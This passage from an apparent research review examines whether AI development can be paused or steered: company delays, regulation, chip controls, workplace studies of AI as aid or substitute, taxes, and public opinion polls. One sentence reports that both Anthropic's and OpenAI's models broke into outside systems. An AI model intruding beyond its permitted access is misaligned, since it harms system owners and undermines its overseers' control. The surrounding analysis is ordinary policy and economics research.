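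Amodei also promised that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make later models more capable. He wants Congress to require every leading laboratory to wait 60 to 90 days. Such a rule limits the payoff from using a new model in research, which restricting the model's release does not do.

Outsiders can't easily measure any of these sacrifices. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date. But Anthropic had disclosed the delay in its October filing for the stock market listing, where a false statement would carry legal risk, so the author believes the schedule did change. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that OpenAI was short of computing power in September and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200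 plan. A slower training schedule may therefore have helped it serve existing customers.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of Amodei's announcement. The rise is weak evidence that investors reward caution, because index funds had to buy the stock that day and careful investors had known about the delay for a month.

AI companies have been more willing to copy their rivals' safety measures than to copy delays. OpenAI promised outside evaluators the same employee-like access that Anthropic had offered. However, TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* observed that, by mid-September, no company that supported slowing down had named a model it would delay. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed an industry-wide slowdown. He noted that Meta had delayed its own AI agent for safety reasons without demanding that others do the same, according to The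 Indian Express' *The AI safety debate*.

### How much delay a lead can buy

If a developer leads its nearest rival by *L* months and stops for *P* months while everyone else continues, the next generation of AI is delayed by *P* or *L* months, whichever is smaller. The delay can't exceed *L* because the rival will build that generation *L* months after the leader would have.

Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. The leading company could therefore delay the frontier by six weeks if it paused for that long, but a one-year pause probably would not delay it by a year. If all the American companies paused together, they could delay it by about a year at most. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches what he calls critical levels could greatly reduce the risk, but a two-year delay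 would require China to slow down too. None of these leads is long enough for enhanced children to grow up.

The formula leaves out how rivals react. If the leader slows down, rivals may slow down too, because they learn from its products, or they may speed up to win its customers.

### The American government

American AI rules have mostly required developers to disclose information. In 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report the training of very large models, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's governor vetoed a stricter safety bill in 2024 but a year later signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York adopted a similar law, the RAISE Act. In 2025 the Senate rejected a proposal to block state AI laws. None of these measures prohibits training a model, and there is no good evidence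 that they slowed AI. They may have redirected some work toward safety.

By September 2026 several companies were asking for stronger rules than the president wanted. On September 29 Trump and the leaders of six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a voluntary accord. Under the accord, each company is expected to have internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the process, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). It sets no penalties and does not specify who will choose the auditors. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

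Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026) reports that Trump wants rapid AI development to stay ahead of China and support economic growth. In 2025 he ordered agencies to speed up permits for large data centers, so on balance his administration has probably accelerated AI.

The companies' requests may also serve their own interests. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* argues that the accord's four measures describe what the large laboratories already do, so if Congress made them law, smaller competitors would bear most of the new costs. That is a reason to examine the details of any law, but a wish to burden rivals doesn't fully explain the requests, because it wouldn't require a company to delay its own next model.

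The government acted with much more force in two other cases. In June 2026 it had Anthropic temporarily stop offering Fable 5 and Mythos 5 outside the United States because of security concerns, according to ASCII.jp's *OpenAIやAnthropicトップが異例の「AI減速」支持* (2026). The government did not need any other country's agreement to restrict access to the models.

The other case was the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The company wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which threatens the company's business with the military and military contractors. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026, although a California court had found a parallel designation unconstitutional. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon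 within hours of the break and said that its contract contained similar limits. The dispute did not visibly slow military AI, because the Pentagon had another supplier.

### Europe, chips and talks with China

The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Since August 2025, companies that offer the most powerful general-purpose models in Europe have had to assess and reduce serious risks. Stricter rules for sensitive uses, such as choosing job applicants, were due in August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027 because technical standards were not ready and European leaders feared falling behind.

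The Act can affect the form AI takes beyond Europe, because when a company assesses a model's risks for European customers, the same work also serves its customers elsewhere. But the Act does not limit how capable a model may be, and most of the leading developers are outside Europe. Its clearest effect so far has been to redirect some effort toward documentation and risk assessment.

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, but it has reversed its decisions several times. In 2025 it blocked a weaker chip that the American company Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, allowed it again a few months later, and in December agreed to let Nvidia sell a stronger one.

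The founder of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on chips, not a lack of money, so the controls probably did slow Chinese developers. In an early 2025 ChinaTalk interview, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, Amodei estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls roughly fourfold each year. If everyone benefits equally from that trend, a developer with a quarter of its rival's computing power is about one year behind. Chip controls can therefore preserve a lead without stopping anyone. American officials want that lead in order to win, so the policy was never meant to slow AI in general. It also gives China a strong reason to develop its own chips.

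American and Chinese officials held talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The agreement limited one use of AI, and neither country gave up any plans to build more capable models. The two governments talked again in July 2026 without agreeing to slow down.

As of December 2026, there is no binding global decision to build, delay or forgo advanced AI. China and the United States signed a declaration on AI risks at a British summit in 2023, but it imposes no duties. A 2024 Council of Europe convention will require the states that ratify it to protect human rights when they use AI. China has not joined, and the convention does not limit what anyone may develop.

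### Competition and early choices

Much of this record fits the view that competition leaves developers little room to choose. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* argues that scientific rivals can sometimes restrain themselves but commercial ones rarely do. Geneticists agreed on safety rules for new DNA techniques at the Asilomar conference in 1975, whereas Boeing hid problems with its 737 Max under pressure from Airbus. In the race game described earlier, a developer that stops alone gets the worst result. Companies have stopped anyway, but only for days or weeks, and they kept selling. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* points out that Anthropic and OpenAI launched new products in early October, after a month of agreement that the race should slow.

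Amodei thinks competition can also spread good behavior. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies often become interested in the practice. thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* objects that Anthropic has to stay near the front to have this influence, which encourages everyone to race faster. Both effects are plausible, and it is hard to say which is larger.

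Drago disagrees with Barnett and colleagues, arguing that the AI boom began with choices that no market demanded. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, although Google might have earned more by keeping it secret. OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit supported by donors who expected no return. In 2022 it released ChatGPT, although most OpenAI employees did not expect it to succeed. Drago believes that decisions like these brought general AI decades closer.

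Drago describes a billion-dollar donation to OpenAI, but donors pledged that amount and gave about $130 million. By 2019 OpenAI had set up a company that could accept investors' money, because donations could not pay for the computing power it wanted. The nonprofit form was a real choice, but OpenAI remained purely nonprofit for only about three years.

Others were also close behind. Researchers had been using attention, the central idea of the transformer, since 2014. Google may have published partly because good researchers wanted to work where they could publish, which would be a less obvious kind of payoff. Anthropic had trained a chatbot similar to ChatGPT by the summer of 2022 and held it back, and Google had one too. If OpenAI had also waited, the boom might have started a few months or a few years later, but it is hard to defend the claim that it would have been delayed by decades.

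Even a shift of a few years would count as steering, but people can steer a technology without being able to choose the outcome. OpenAI's founders hoped to keep powerful AI from serving only one company's interests, but they ended up helping to start a race among several companies.

A small group probably had more influence in 2015 than it would now, because donors could then start a leading laboratory with less money than OpenAI now spends in a day. Scarce researchers still have some power, and Drago hopes they will use it to build AI that assists people. But he gives a discouraging example, in which Meta reportedly offered one researcher a billion dollars, was refused, and hired him after adding another 500 million.

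### Looking for a comparison

No one can observe what would have happened if Google had kept the transformer secret or OpenAI had trained through August 2026. We can learn from reports who made individual decisions and what they hoped for, but a delay in one company's schedule may not have changed when the next level of AI arrived.

Amodei and others left OpenAI because they thought its leaders did not take safety seriously enough. At the Council on Foreign Relations, he described the years since as almost "a side-by-side experiment". Anthropic has differed from OpenAI in some ways, such as investing early in studying what happens inside its models. But both companies now sell similar products, have had models break into outside systems, and use AI to speed up their research. This resemblance fits the view that competition determines the outcome. It is not strong proof, because the companies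 hire each other's employees, copy each other's methods and need money from the same kinds of investors.

Chinese developers, who work under a different government and with fewer advanced chips, have also built large language models, several months behind the American ones. They had read the transformer paper and seen ChatGPT succeed, so their models are weaker evidence of convergence than if they had started independently. It is unclear what they would have built if nobody in California had gone first.

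## Experiments and usage data on AI as aid or substitute at work

The leading AI companies sell similar products, many of which can either assist a worker or do a whole task alone. Barnett and colleagues' thesis applies to the choice between these uses, since they expect market forces to determine what form AI takes as well as when it arrives.

Barnett and colleagues illustrate their argument with room cleaning. A vacuum cleaner or a robotic arm helps a person clean faster, but someone still has to be in every room. A robot that works alone removes that limit, so a company could build a thousand robots and clean a thousand rooms at once. Barnett and colleagues think the same is true of virtually every job and conclude that full automation is inevitable.

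Drago replies that tools for workers can stay competitive as long as people can make up for AI's weaknesses. He also expects a "countermarket", in which people pay for tools that keep them employable. Such tools would have far more customers than systems that companies buy to replace staff, so their makers could learn faster and cut costs, as solar manufacturers did. Drago concedes that timing matters, because people who have already lost their income can't buy much. Barnett himself once guessed there was a one in three chance that wages would fall below subsistence within 20 years. Both sides have commercial interests in the debate. Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, which is developing AI that serves individual people.

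### When a person is worth the cost

Both could be right, depending on how often checking AI's work prevents a mistake. Suppose a worker who earns $40 an hour spends 15 minutes checking a task that AI has done, so the check costs $10, and an undetected mistake costs $1,000. The check is worth paying for if it prevents a mistake in more than 1% of tasks. It saves $50 on average if it prevents one in 5% of tasks, but only $5 if it prevents one in 0.5%.

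As AI makes fewer mistakes, employers should therefore drop the human check first where mistakes do little harm, and much later where they do great harm. The weaknesses Drago describes determine how long that takes. But this holds only if the person improves the result, and in experiments the person often didn't.

### Customer support

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2024), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 customer support agents at a large American software company. The company introduced an assistant built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, to different agents at different times, so the economists could compare agents who had it with those still waiting for it. The assistant suggested replies during text chats, and agents could edit or ignore them.

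Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Less skilled and less experienced agents resolved 30% more. Assisted agents with two months on the job did as well as unassisted agents with more than six months. The best agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly.

When software outages disabled the assistant, agents who had used it still did better than before they had it. They had learned from it, as they might have from an experienced colleague. This lasting improvement is ordinary learning, so the study doesn't provide evidence about biological augmentation. No experiment or usage record in this field involves a drug, an implant or a selected embryo.

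*Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a more recent field experiment in customer service at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company. In the experiment, agents with an AI assistant replied faster and took a more active part in the conversation, even in later stages of a chat where the assistant no longer operated. Customers also had to upload fewer pictures to explain their problems.

These gains from tool augmentation are real, but they don't show that the tool will continue to need a human user. Brynjolfsson and colleagues did not test what the assistant could do without a human agent, and they had no data on wages or the company's overall demand for workers. They note that companies might respond to more productive novices by hiring more of them or by looking for AI that replaces them.

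### Human and AI against the better of the two

To find out whether a person adds anything, an experiment has to test the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 such experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expressed the results as Hedges' *g*, roughly the difference between two average scores, measured in standard deviations.

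Humans working with AI outperformed humans alone by 0.64 on average, but did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23. The result depended mainly on which was better alone. When the human was better, the combination outperformed the human alone by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54.

One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks. The AI was right 73% of the time when spotting fake hotel reviews, compared with 55% for people and 69% for the two together. The AI was also right 73% of the time when classifying pictures of birds, but people were right 81% of the time and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

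In over 95% of the systems, the human made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice. Only three experiments gave the human and the AI each a fixed part of the task, so the poor average partly reflects a single way of working together. Results were better when people created something, such as a text or an image, than when they chose among given options.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) updates the 2024 analysis for generative AI only, which produces text, images or code. AI agents searched the literature and extracted results from 420 papers, and the researchers checked small samples of the work. Human-AI combinations beat humans alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of human or AI alone by 0.35. Combinations that divided the work between human and AI did better than others, a difference that had not been statistically significant in the 2024 analysis. Only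 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included a test of the AI alone, so more than 90% can't show whether the human was needed.

### Programmers

Programmers were among the first to use AI heavily, but measuring the benefit has been difficult. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran a trial at METR with 16 programmers, who completed 246 tasks in projects they knew well. The trial randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each task. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterward they believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

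METR (2026) repeated the experiment with later tools. Programmers from the original group now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, or about 49 minutes for an hour's work, though the range ran from 37 to 65 minutes. Newly recruited programmers took 4% less time, and their range also included no benefit. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, calls the original group's result essentially unchanged. But METR reports a reduction in time as a negative number, so the estimate went from a slowdown to a speedup.

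The true benefit was probably larger, because the experiment missed many of the tasks on which AI would have helped most. According to Dubach, who writes about the economics of technology, 30% to 50% of the programmers held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI.

Speeding up individual programmers doesn't necessarily speed up their team. *Vibe Coding* also cites records of 22,000 programmers who produced more with AI, but whose code review time and bugs per programmer grew several times faster than their output. In such teams, human checking limits output, as Barnett and colleagues would predict. But removing the checks while bugs are increasing would be risky, which supports Drago.

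### Whether the human contribution is shrinking

The two pooled analyses do not show whether people contribute less as models improve. The shortfall of people working with AI, compared with the better of the person or the AI alone, grew from 0.23 to 0.35, but the 95% interval for that change runs from an increase of about 0.35 to a decrease of about 0.11. Excluding the most unusual experiments lowers the 2026 shortfall to 0.20. The studies also used different tasks and people, and the update does not compare generations of models.

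The 2024 breakdown gives a better reason to expect a decline. Let *s* be the share of tasks on which AI alone beats a human alone. If the two average effects stay the same, the average benefit of combining them, compared with using the better one, is

0.46 × (1 − *s*) − 0.54 × *s* = 0.46 − *s*.

If these effects stay the same, combining people and AI stops improving results on average once AI is better at 46% of tasks, and the average falls further with each additional task at which AI becomes better. The effects may change, because people could learn when to defer to a better system. Someone who always deferred would not make the results worse, but an employer would have little reason to pay for the extra time.

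Some medical decisions may already be past that point. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares treatment decisions in primary care. Anthropic's Opus model scored 90.3 out of 100 for choosing diagnostic tests, while physicians scored 66.9. Physicians were rated poor or very poor in 20.7% of cases and Opus in 4.7%. If the scores reflect how well each would treat real patients, a physician who often overruled the model would probably make its decisions worse.

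*HAS-Bench* (2026), which tested AI agents in fields such as coding and airline service, found more benefit from human involvement. Human participation raised the agents' success rate by an average of 8.4 percentage points. The largest gains were 16.9 points for GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, and 13.7 for its smaller version. This fits the idea that older models need more help, but the smaller version gained less despite being weaker, perhaps because it used the help less effectively. Some tasks also required information or permission that only the human could give, and better reasoning would not remove that need.

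People also help by correcting AI along the way. *The Anthropic Economic Index Report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) studied transcripts of Claude's work from November 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* reports that when businesses sent tasks to Claude through software, its success rate fell to 50% for tasks that would take a person 3.5 hours. In chats, where users could correct Claude, the rate would not fall to 50% until tasks reached about 19 hours. But correction may explain only part of the difference, because chat users choose what to ask for and may bring easier tasks, and Claude itself judged whether each task had succeeded.

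Chess has gone furthest along this path. In the mid-2000s, people working with chess programs won tournaments that programs could also enter alone, but today's best programs gain very little from a human partner. The human contribution is probably shrinking fastest in work like this, where a person only judges the AI's answer, and should last longer where the person supplies facts, corrections or consent.

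### Automated and augmented use of Claude

Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, separates "automated" from "augmented" use. Anthropic (2026) counts a conversation as automated if the user asks Claude to complete a task with little or no further input. This includes single instructions, such as a request to translate a document, and "feedback loops" in which the user keeps asking for changes to the result. In augmented use, the user and Claude collaborate, and Claude complements the user's abilities.

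The shares of augmented and automated conversations on the chat service have changed little. In the first edition, Handa, Tamkin and colleagues classed 57% as augmented and 43% as automated. Anthropic reports that about half were automated by September 2025. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that 52% were augmented in November 2025 and 53% in February 2026.

Businesses that build Claude into their own software automate much more. In the September 2025 edition, 77% of their use was classed as automation. Anthropic (2026) reported in March that augmentation had risen slightly among these businesses too. PPC Land describes a sharp fall in their automation but attributes it to a change in how workflows were classified, so the businesses may not have started involving people more.

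These percentages don't measure how many jobs AI replaces. A lawyer who asks Claude to translate a letter has automated the translation but still handles the case. The percentages also count every conversation equally, regardless of length. If nine people each chat with Claude for half an hour and a tenth person has it work alone for ten hours, 90% of the sessions are augmented, but 69% of the hours are automated.

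Product design seems to affect how much people delegate. Anthropic's June 2026 report rated Claude's autonomy from 1 to 5 and found it 0.37 points higher in Claude Code, a product for programming and other long tasks, than in chat and Cowork, a product for office work. About two-thirds of the gap came from people delegating more on the same kinds of task. Producing a blog post typically took 13 rounds of conversation in chat or Cowork, but a single human prompt in Claude Code.

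The gap was 0.26 points even when both products used Anthropic's Sonnet model. People may choose Claude Code because they want to delegate, so product design may not explain the whole gap. Still, the same model can serve as an aid or a substitute, and the company that designs the product has some influence over which.

### Fewer new jobs

Some of the clearest evidence for Barnett and colleagues' argument about human time comes from Anthropic's own workforce. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026 AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* put the ratio in research teams at 19 to one. Even employees outside technical jobs would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote.

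TechRadar's *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting older* adds that in interactive sessions, Claude spent about 80% of its time waiting for a person. Without the wait, those sessions could have run up to five times as fast, so a company has a strong reason to remove the person if the work stays good enough. A year earlier, Anthropic's engineers had said they could fully delegate at most 20% of their work (Shibu, 2025, *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI*).

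Junior employees fell from 27% to 9% of Anthropic's new technical hires, although its technical staff kept growing. Each engineer submitted about five times as many pieces of code in May 2026 as in the previous December, while deals per salesperson rose only 1.7-fold and hires per recruiter 1.4-fold. Selling and recruiting depend more on other people's time, and Anthropic still leaves sales calls and job interviews to humans. Submitted code is also a poor measure of value, because programmers can submit more code without improving the product.

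Other companies seem to be following a similar course. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) is based on 66 interviews its economists conducted at 58 American companies that use Claude. Qubit's *Nem rúgnak ki, csak nem vesznek fel* (2026) reports that only two of the companies had eliminated a role and laid someone off, but two-thirds were hiring fewer people than they would have without AI. Ten had hired more people because of AI, mostly to introduce and support it. Nine had cut contractors; one, a financial company, dropped well over a hundred programmers and data processors abroad.

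These companies are all Anthropic's customers and not a representative sample. But the interviews suggest that layoffs are a poor measure of substitution, because a company can replace workers by leaving new positions unfilled, and the people it would have hired can't be identified.

The interviews also contain evidence for Drago's side. Automation ordered by management often stalled, because building a good system required experts who didn't want to help replace themselves. The companies that gained most had reorganized work around AI and given employees responsibility for a whole process. Yet a reorganized company may need fewer people, so AI that helps one worker can replace another.

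### Young workers and the payroll evidence

If employers replace people with AI by hiring fewer of them, young workers should be affected first. In 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen looked for this effect in records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. From late 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 13% relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The fall was concentrated in occupations where, by Anthropic's classification, people mostly use AI to automate tasks, and did not appear where they mostly use it as an aid.

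Critics point instead to the rise in interest rates in 2022 and to technology companies' unusually heavy hiring during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors compared occupations within the same company, which removes the effect of any shock that hits all of a company's jobs equally. But the same pattern would still appear if companies had hired too many junior programmers in particular. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked workers' use of chatbots to official records of pay and hours, and found almost no effect on either through 2024.

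Anthropic's economists found a similar but weaker signal in a March 2026 study. Rediff's *Anthropic Study* (2026) reports that they saw no mass unemployment but some slowing in the hiring of young people. State of AI, a website on AI adoption, reports that hiring of people aged 22 to 25 into occupations exposed to AI fell by 14%, a barely statistically significant drop. Older workers showed no such effect. The Australian site Switzer notes that some young people may have stayed in their old jobs, chosen other occupations or gone back to study.

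Together, these studies make it likely that AI has reduced hiring of beginners in some occupations, but the size of the effect remains very uncertain. They also can't show whether these companies will need more experienced workers later, when the beginners they didn't hire would have become experts.

### Taxes on people and machines

An employer's choice between an aid and a substitute also depends on taxes. In 2020 Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated that the United States taxed labor at an effective rate of roughly 25% to 33%. The rate on equipment and software was about 10% in the 2010s and fell to about 5% after a 2017 tax reform. Wages are subject to income and payroll taxes, while a company can quickly deduct the cost of a machine from its taxable profit, along with the interest on a loan to buy it.

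Suppose a worker would do a job for $75 after tax and a machine could do it for $90 before tax. If taxes make up 25% of what the employer pays for labor and 5% of what it pays for the machine, the worker costs $100 and the machine about $95. The employer chooses the machine, although the worker could do the job with fewer resources. If both rates were 15%, the worker would cost about $88 and the machine about $106.

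Acemoglu and his co-authors calculated that the best tax rates would be about 18% on labor and 27% on capital, and that adopting them would raise employment by about 4%. In the earlier example of a worker who checks AI's output, removing a 25% tax would lower the cost of a check from $10 to $7.50. The check would then be worth paying for if it prevented a mistake in more than 0.75% of tasks, instead of 1%.

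A higher tax on equipment would fall on machines that help workers as well as those that replace them. A hospital might get the same deduction for diagnostic software as for a robot that replaces a porter. The estimates also predate today's AI, which most companies rent. Companies can deduct the rent as an ordinary expense, just as they deduct wages, but workers owe tax on their wages and no such tax applies to the software.

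In 2025 Congress permanently allowed companies to deduct the full cost of most new equipment immediately. This raised the payoff from machines, whether or not legislators meant to encourage automation. A different tax law would lead the same profit-seeking employers to keep more people, so it is hard to attribute automation to market forces alone.

### Proposals for AI that makes skills more valuable

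In 2023, Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson proposed redirecting AI toward tools that would let people such as nurses, teachers and electricians do more expert work. They recommended equal taxes on labor and equipment, public funding for research on such tools, more say for workers, and government experts who could judge whether AI for schools and hospitals complements the staff.

Drago would give each person an AI that is tailored to their values and experience and works only for them. He also wants cheap models that small groups can run on their own computers, and powerful tools for narrow problems, like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. A personal AI could use knowledge its owner has never written down, which a general model lacks. But Brynjolfsson's argument in *The Turing Trap* implies that the owner would have to keep control of that knowledge to keep any bargaining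 power.

There is little evidence so far that these proposals have changed what the largest companies build. Workshop Labs is working on personal models, but Anthropic's June 2026 report describes rapid growth in products that work on long tasks with less supervision. The companies in the report's interviews that gave employees broader roles did so because this made the work more valuable, and many of them also hired fewer people.

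## Surveys of what the public, workers and experts want and expect

Proposals for AI that makes skills more valuable assume that workers want such tools. Researchers can use surveys to check this and to help test the third part of the claim, that funders, competitors and buyers decide what gets built. If most of a group wants one thing and developers build another, that group is not steering development. If developers build what the group wants, that is weaker evidence that the group is steering, because people may come to want what companies already sell.

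### What workers want automated

Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, asked 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations about 844 computer tasks from their own jobs. The workers first considered whether they enjoyed a task and feared losing their job. Then, assuming an AI could do the whole task, they rated how much they would want it to do so, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("entirely"). The average rating was above 3 for 46.1% of all tasks, but for only 17.1% of tasks in arts, design and media. The most common reason for wanting automation was to free up time for more valuable work.

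The researchers also had 52 AI specialists rate how well the AI of early 2025 could do each task. The two ratings together divide the tasks into four groups:

| | AI could do it | AI could not yet do it |
|---|---|---|
| Workers' desire was high | 43.1% | 12.7% |
| Workers' desire was low | 31.6% | 12.6% |

To see what companies were building, Shao and colleagues used a language model to match 1,723 AI companies backed by Y Combinator, a start-up investor, to the tasks of their intended users. Of these matches, 41.0% fell on tasks that workers had little desire to automate, which the researchers call a critical mismatch. But those tasks make up a similar share of all tasks, 44.2%, so the start-ups seem to have neither favored nor avoided them.

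The survey may have missed a real connection because workers disagreed widely about the same task. The task explained only about 5% of the variation in their answers. With about eight answers per task, roughly 70% of the variation in the task averages would come from who happened to answer.

Workers also seemed to want to stay involved. In 47 of the 104 occupations, an equal partnership with AI was the most common choice, and on 47.5% of tasks workers chose more human involvement than the specialists thought necessary. However, workers were asked how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively", so their answers reflect what they thought the task required, which may differ from what they wanted.

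### Slowing AI or forbidding superintelligence

In August 2023, 72% of 1,001 American voters wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up, according to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*. In October 2026, 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8% thought it too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. The questions differ, so we can't tell from these figures whether opinion softened. Between the two polls, AI companies' revenue multiplied and progress at Anthropic sped up. A lasting majority for slowing AI down did not get its way, though AI might have developed even faster if the public had been enthusiastic.

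Majorities also support stronger measures when pollsters describe them one at a time:

- Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) asked 1,509 American adults about a temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations are in place. It found 67% in favor and 16% opposed.
- In a poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, 64% of American adults said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until scientists agree it is safe, or ever. Only 5% wanted it as quickly as possible.
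- Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reports that more than two-thirds of American voters agreed in September 2026 with a proposed law to pause AI development until safeguards exist and to ban superintelligence.

Support for a ban falls sharply when people can choose a milder rule. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 1,007 likely voters from online panels chose between pairs of policies. A ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe beat no regulation by 63% to 17%, but lost to mandatory safety standards by 66% to 21%. These answers are consistent, because a voter can prefer standards to a ban and a ban to no regulation. At least 29% of the voters must hold both preferences, since 63% and 66% add up to 29 points more than 100%.

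How a question is asked also affects the answers. In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they control it. People tend to agree with statements that sound reasonable, and this one mentioned no downside. When Gallup did mention one, 80% of American adults still wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred faster development.

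Most Americans want delay and redesign more than prevention. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a survey of 2,051 adults, found that very few wanted to stop AI completely and that most thought the United States had to develop it faster than China. A politician who promised to slow AI down and also to stay ahead of China could claim public support for both promises, although they may conflict.

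Most of these polls are American. In Britain, 60% of 2,344 adults supported outlawing smarter-than-human AI in a January 2025 YouGov poll for ControlAI, another group that campaigns for limits. Concern about AI varies widely between countries. In a Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries that year, about half of Americans but only 16% of South Koreans were more concerned than excited about it. The survey did not cover China, which would have to cooperate for a slowdown to last.

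Government policy has matched these wishes only in part. The AI Policy Institute's respondents preferred mandatory government review of the most capable models over voluntary review, by 65% to 22%. Three months later, the president and six companies signed a voluntary accord. But the Senate had already rejected a proposal to block state laws, and only 16% of respondents wanted to bar states from regulating AI.

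### Approving of embryo selection and using it

People may approve of a technology they would never use, or use one they think is bad for society. Meyer, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Public views on polygenic screening of embryos*, asked about approval and use separately in a survey of 6,823 American adults. Each person answered about embryo selection, gene editing or a course for the SAT, an American college admission test. The researchers asked them to suppose that the service was free and safe and would raise their child's chance of attending a top-100 college from 3% to 5%. Those asked about either genetic service also had to imagine that they were already using IVF.

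In *Singaporean attitudes to cognitive enhancement*, Haining, Toh and colleagues (2025) asked nearly the same questions of 1,438 people in Singapore, where the law permits neither genetic service.

| Service | No moral objection, US | More likely than not to use, US | No moral objection, Singapore | More likely than not to use, Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embryo selection | 58% | 38% | 68% | 58% |
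| Gene editing | 41% | 28% | 54% | 47% |
| Test preparation | 76% | 68% | 90% | 78% |

The gap between approval and use is partly due to wording, because the moral question covered "medical and nonmedical traits" while the question about use concerned only education. In *Public Attitudes, Interests, and Concerns Regarding Polygenic Embryo Screening*, Furrer, Barlevy and colleagues (2024) surveyed about 1,430 Americans and found that 72% approved of screening in general but only 36.9% approved of it for intelligence. That is almost the same as the 38% in Meyer and colleagues' survey who would probably use it for education.

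Interest also depends on whether a person would have to go through IVF just for the screening. In Furrer and colleagues' survey, 82% were at least slightly interested in screening if they were already having IVF, but only 30% would probably or definitely consider IVF just to get it. The typical interested person would pay at most $1,000, far less than most companies charge.

Many of these opinions are not firm. Furrer and colleagues showed a separate group of 192 people a list of 13 possible problems, such as false expectations and eugenics, either at the start or at the end of the survey. Approval was 71% among those who saw the list last and 43% among those who saw it first. Most of the difference was because more people who saw the list first were unsure; their disapproval was only about 4 points higher. A 2024 review, *Screening embryos for polygenic disease risk*, warns that high approval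 may reflect first impressions.

An experiment by Edmond Awad and colleagues suggests that people may act on information they would not have asked for. The Uehiro Oxford Institute's *People say they would not want to test embryos for traits* reports that 65% of 735 Americans said they would test embryos for low IQ, compared with 79% for heart disease. Another 732 people chose between pairs of embryos after seeing genetic information about them. They were 32 percentage points less likely to pick an embryo with an above-average chance of low IQ than one with an average chance. The pattern was similar among 623 people in China.

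Awad and colleagues asked about avoiding low IQ, which probably attracts more support than selecting for high IQ. Their scenarios also made the predictions look more reliable than they are.

Attitudes outside the United States can be very different. *Human cognitive enhancement and reprogenetic technologies in Malaysia* found that about 55% of Muslim undergraduates at one university opposed polygenic embryo screening and 20.5% supported it. These students can't represent the whole country, but their answers are a reason not to assume that people elsewhere share American views.

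### Brain implants for healthy people

Fewer people want implants. Pew Research Center's *AI and Human Enhancement* reports that in late 2021, 13% of American adults thought widespread use of brain chips to process information faster would be good for society, and 56% thought it would be bad. 20% would want a chip for themselves, so at least 7% would want one without thinking its widespread use would be good for society. Most adults (77%) supported implants that help paralyzed people move.

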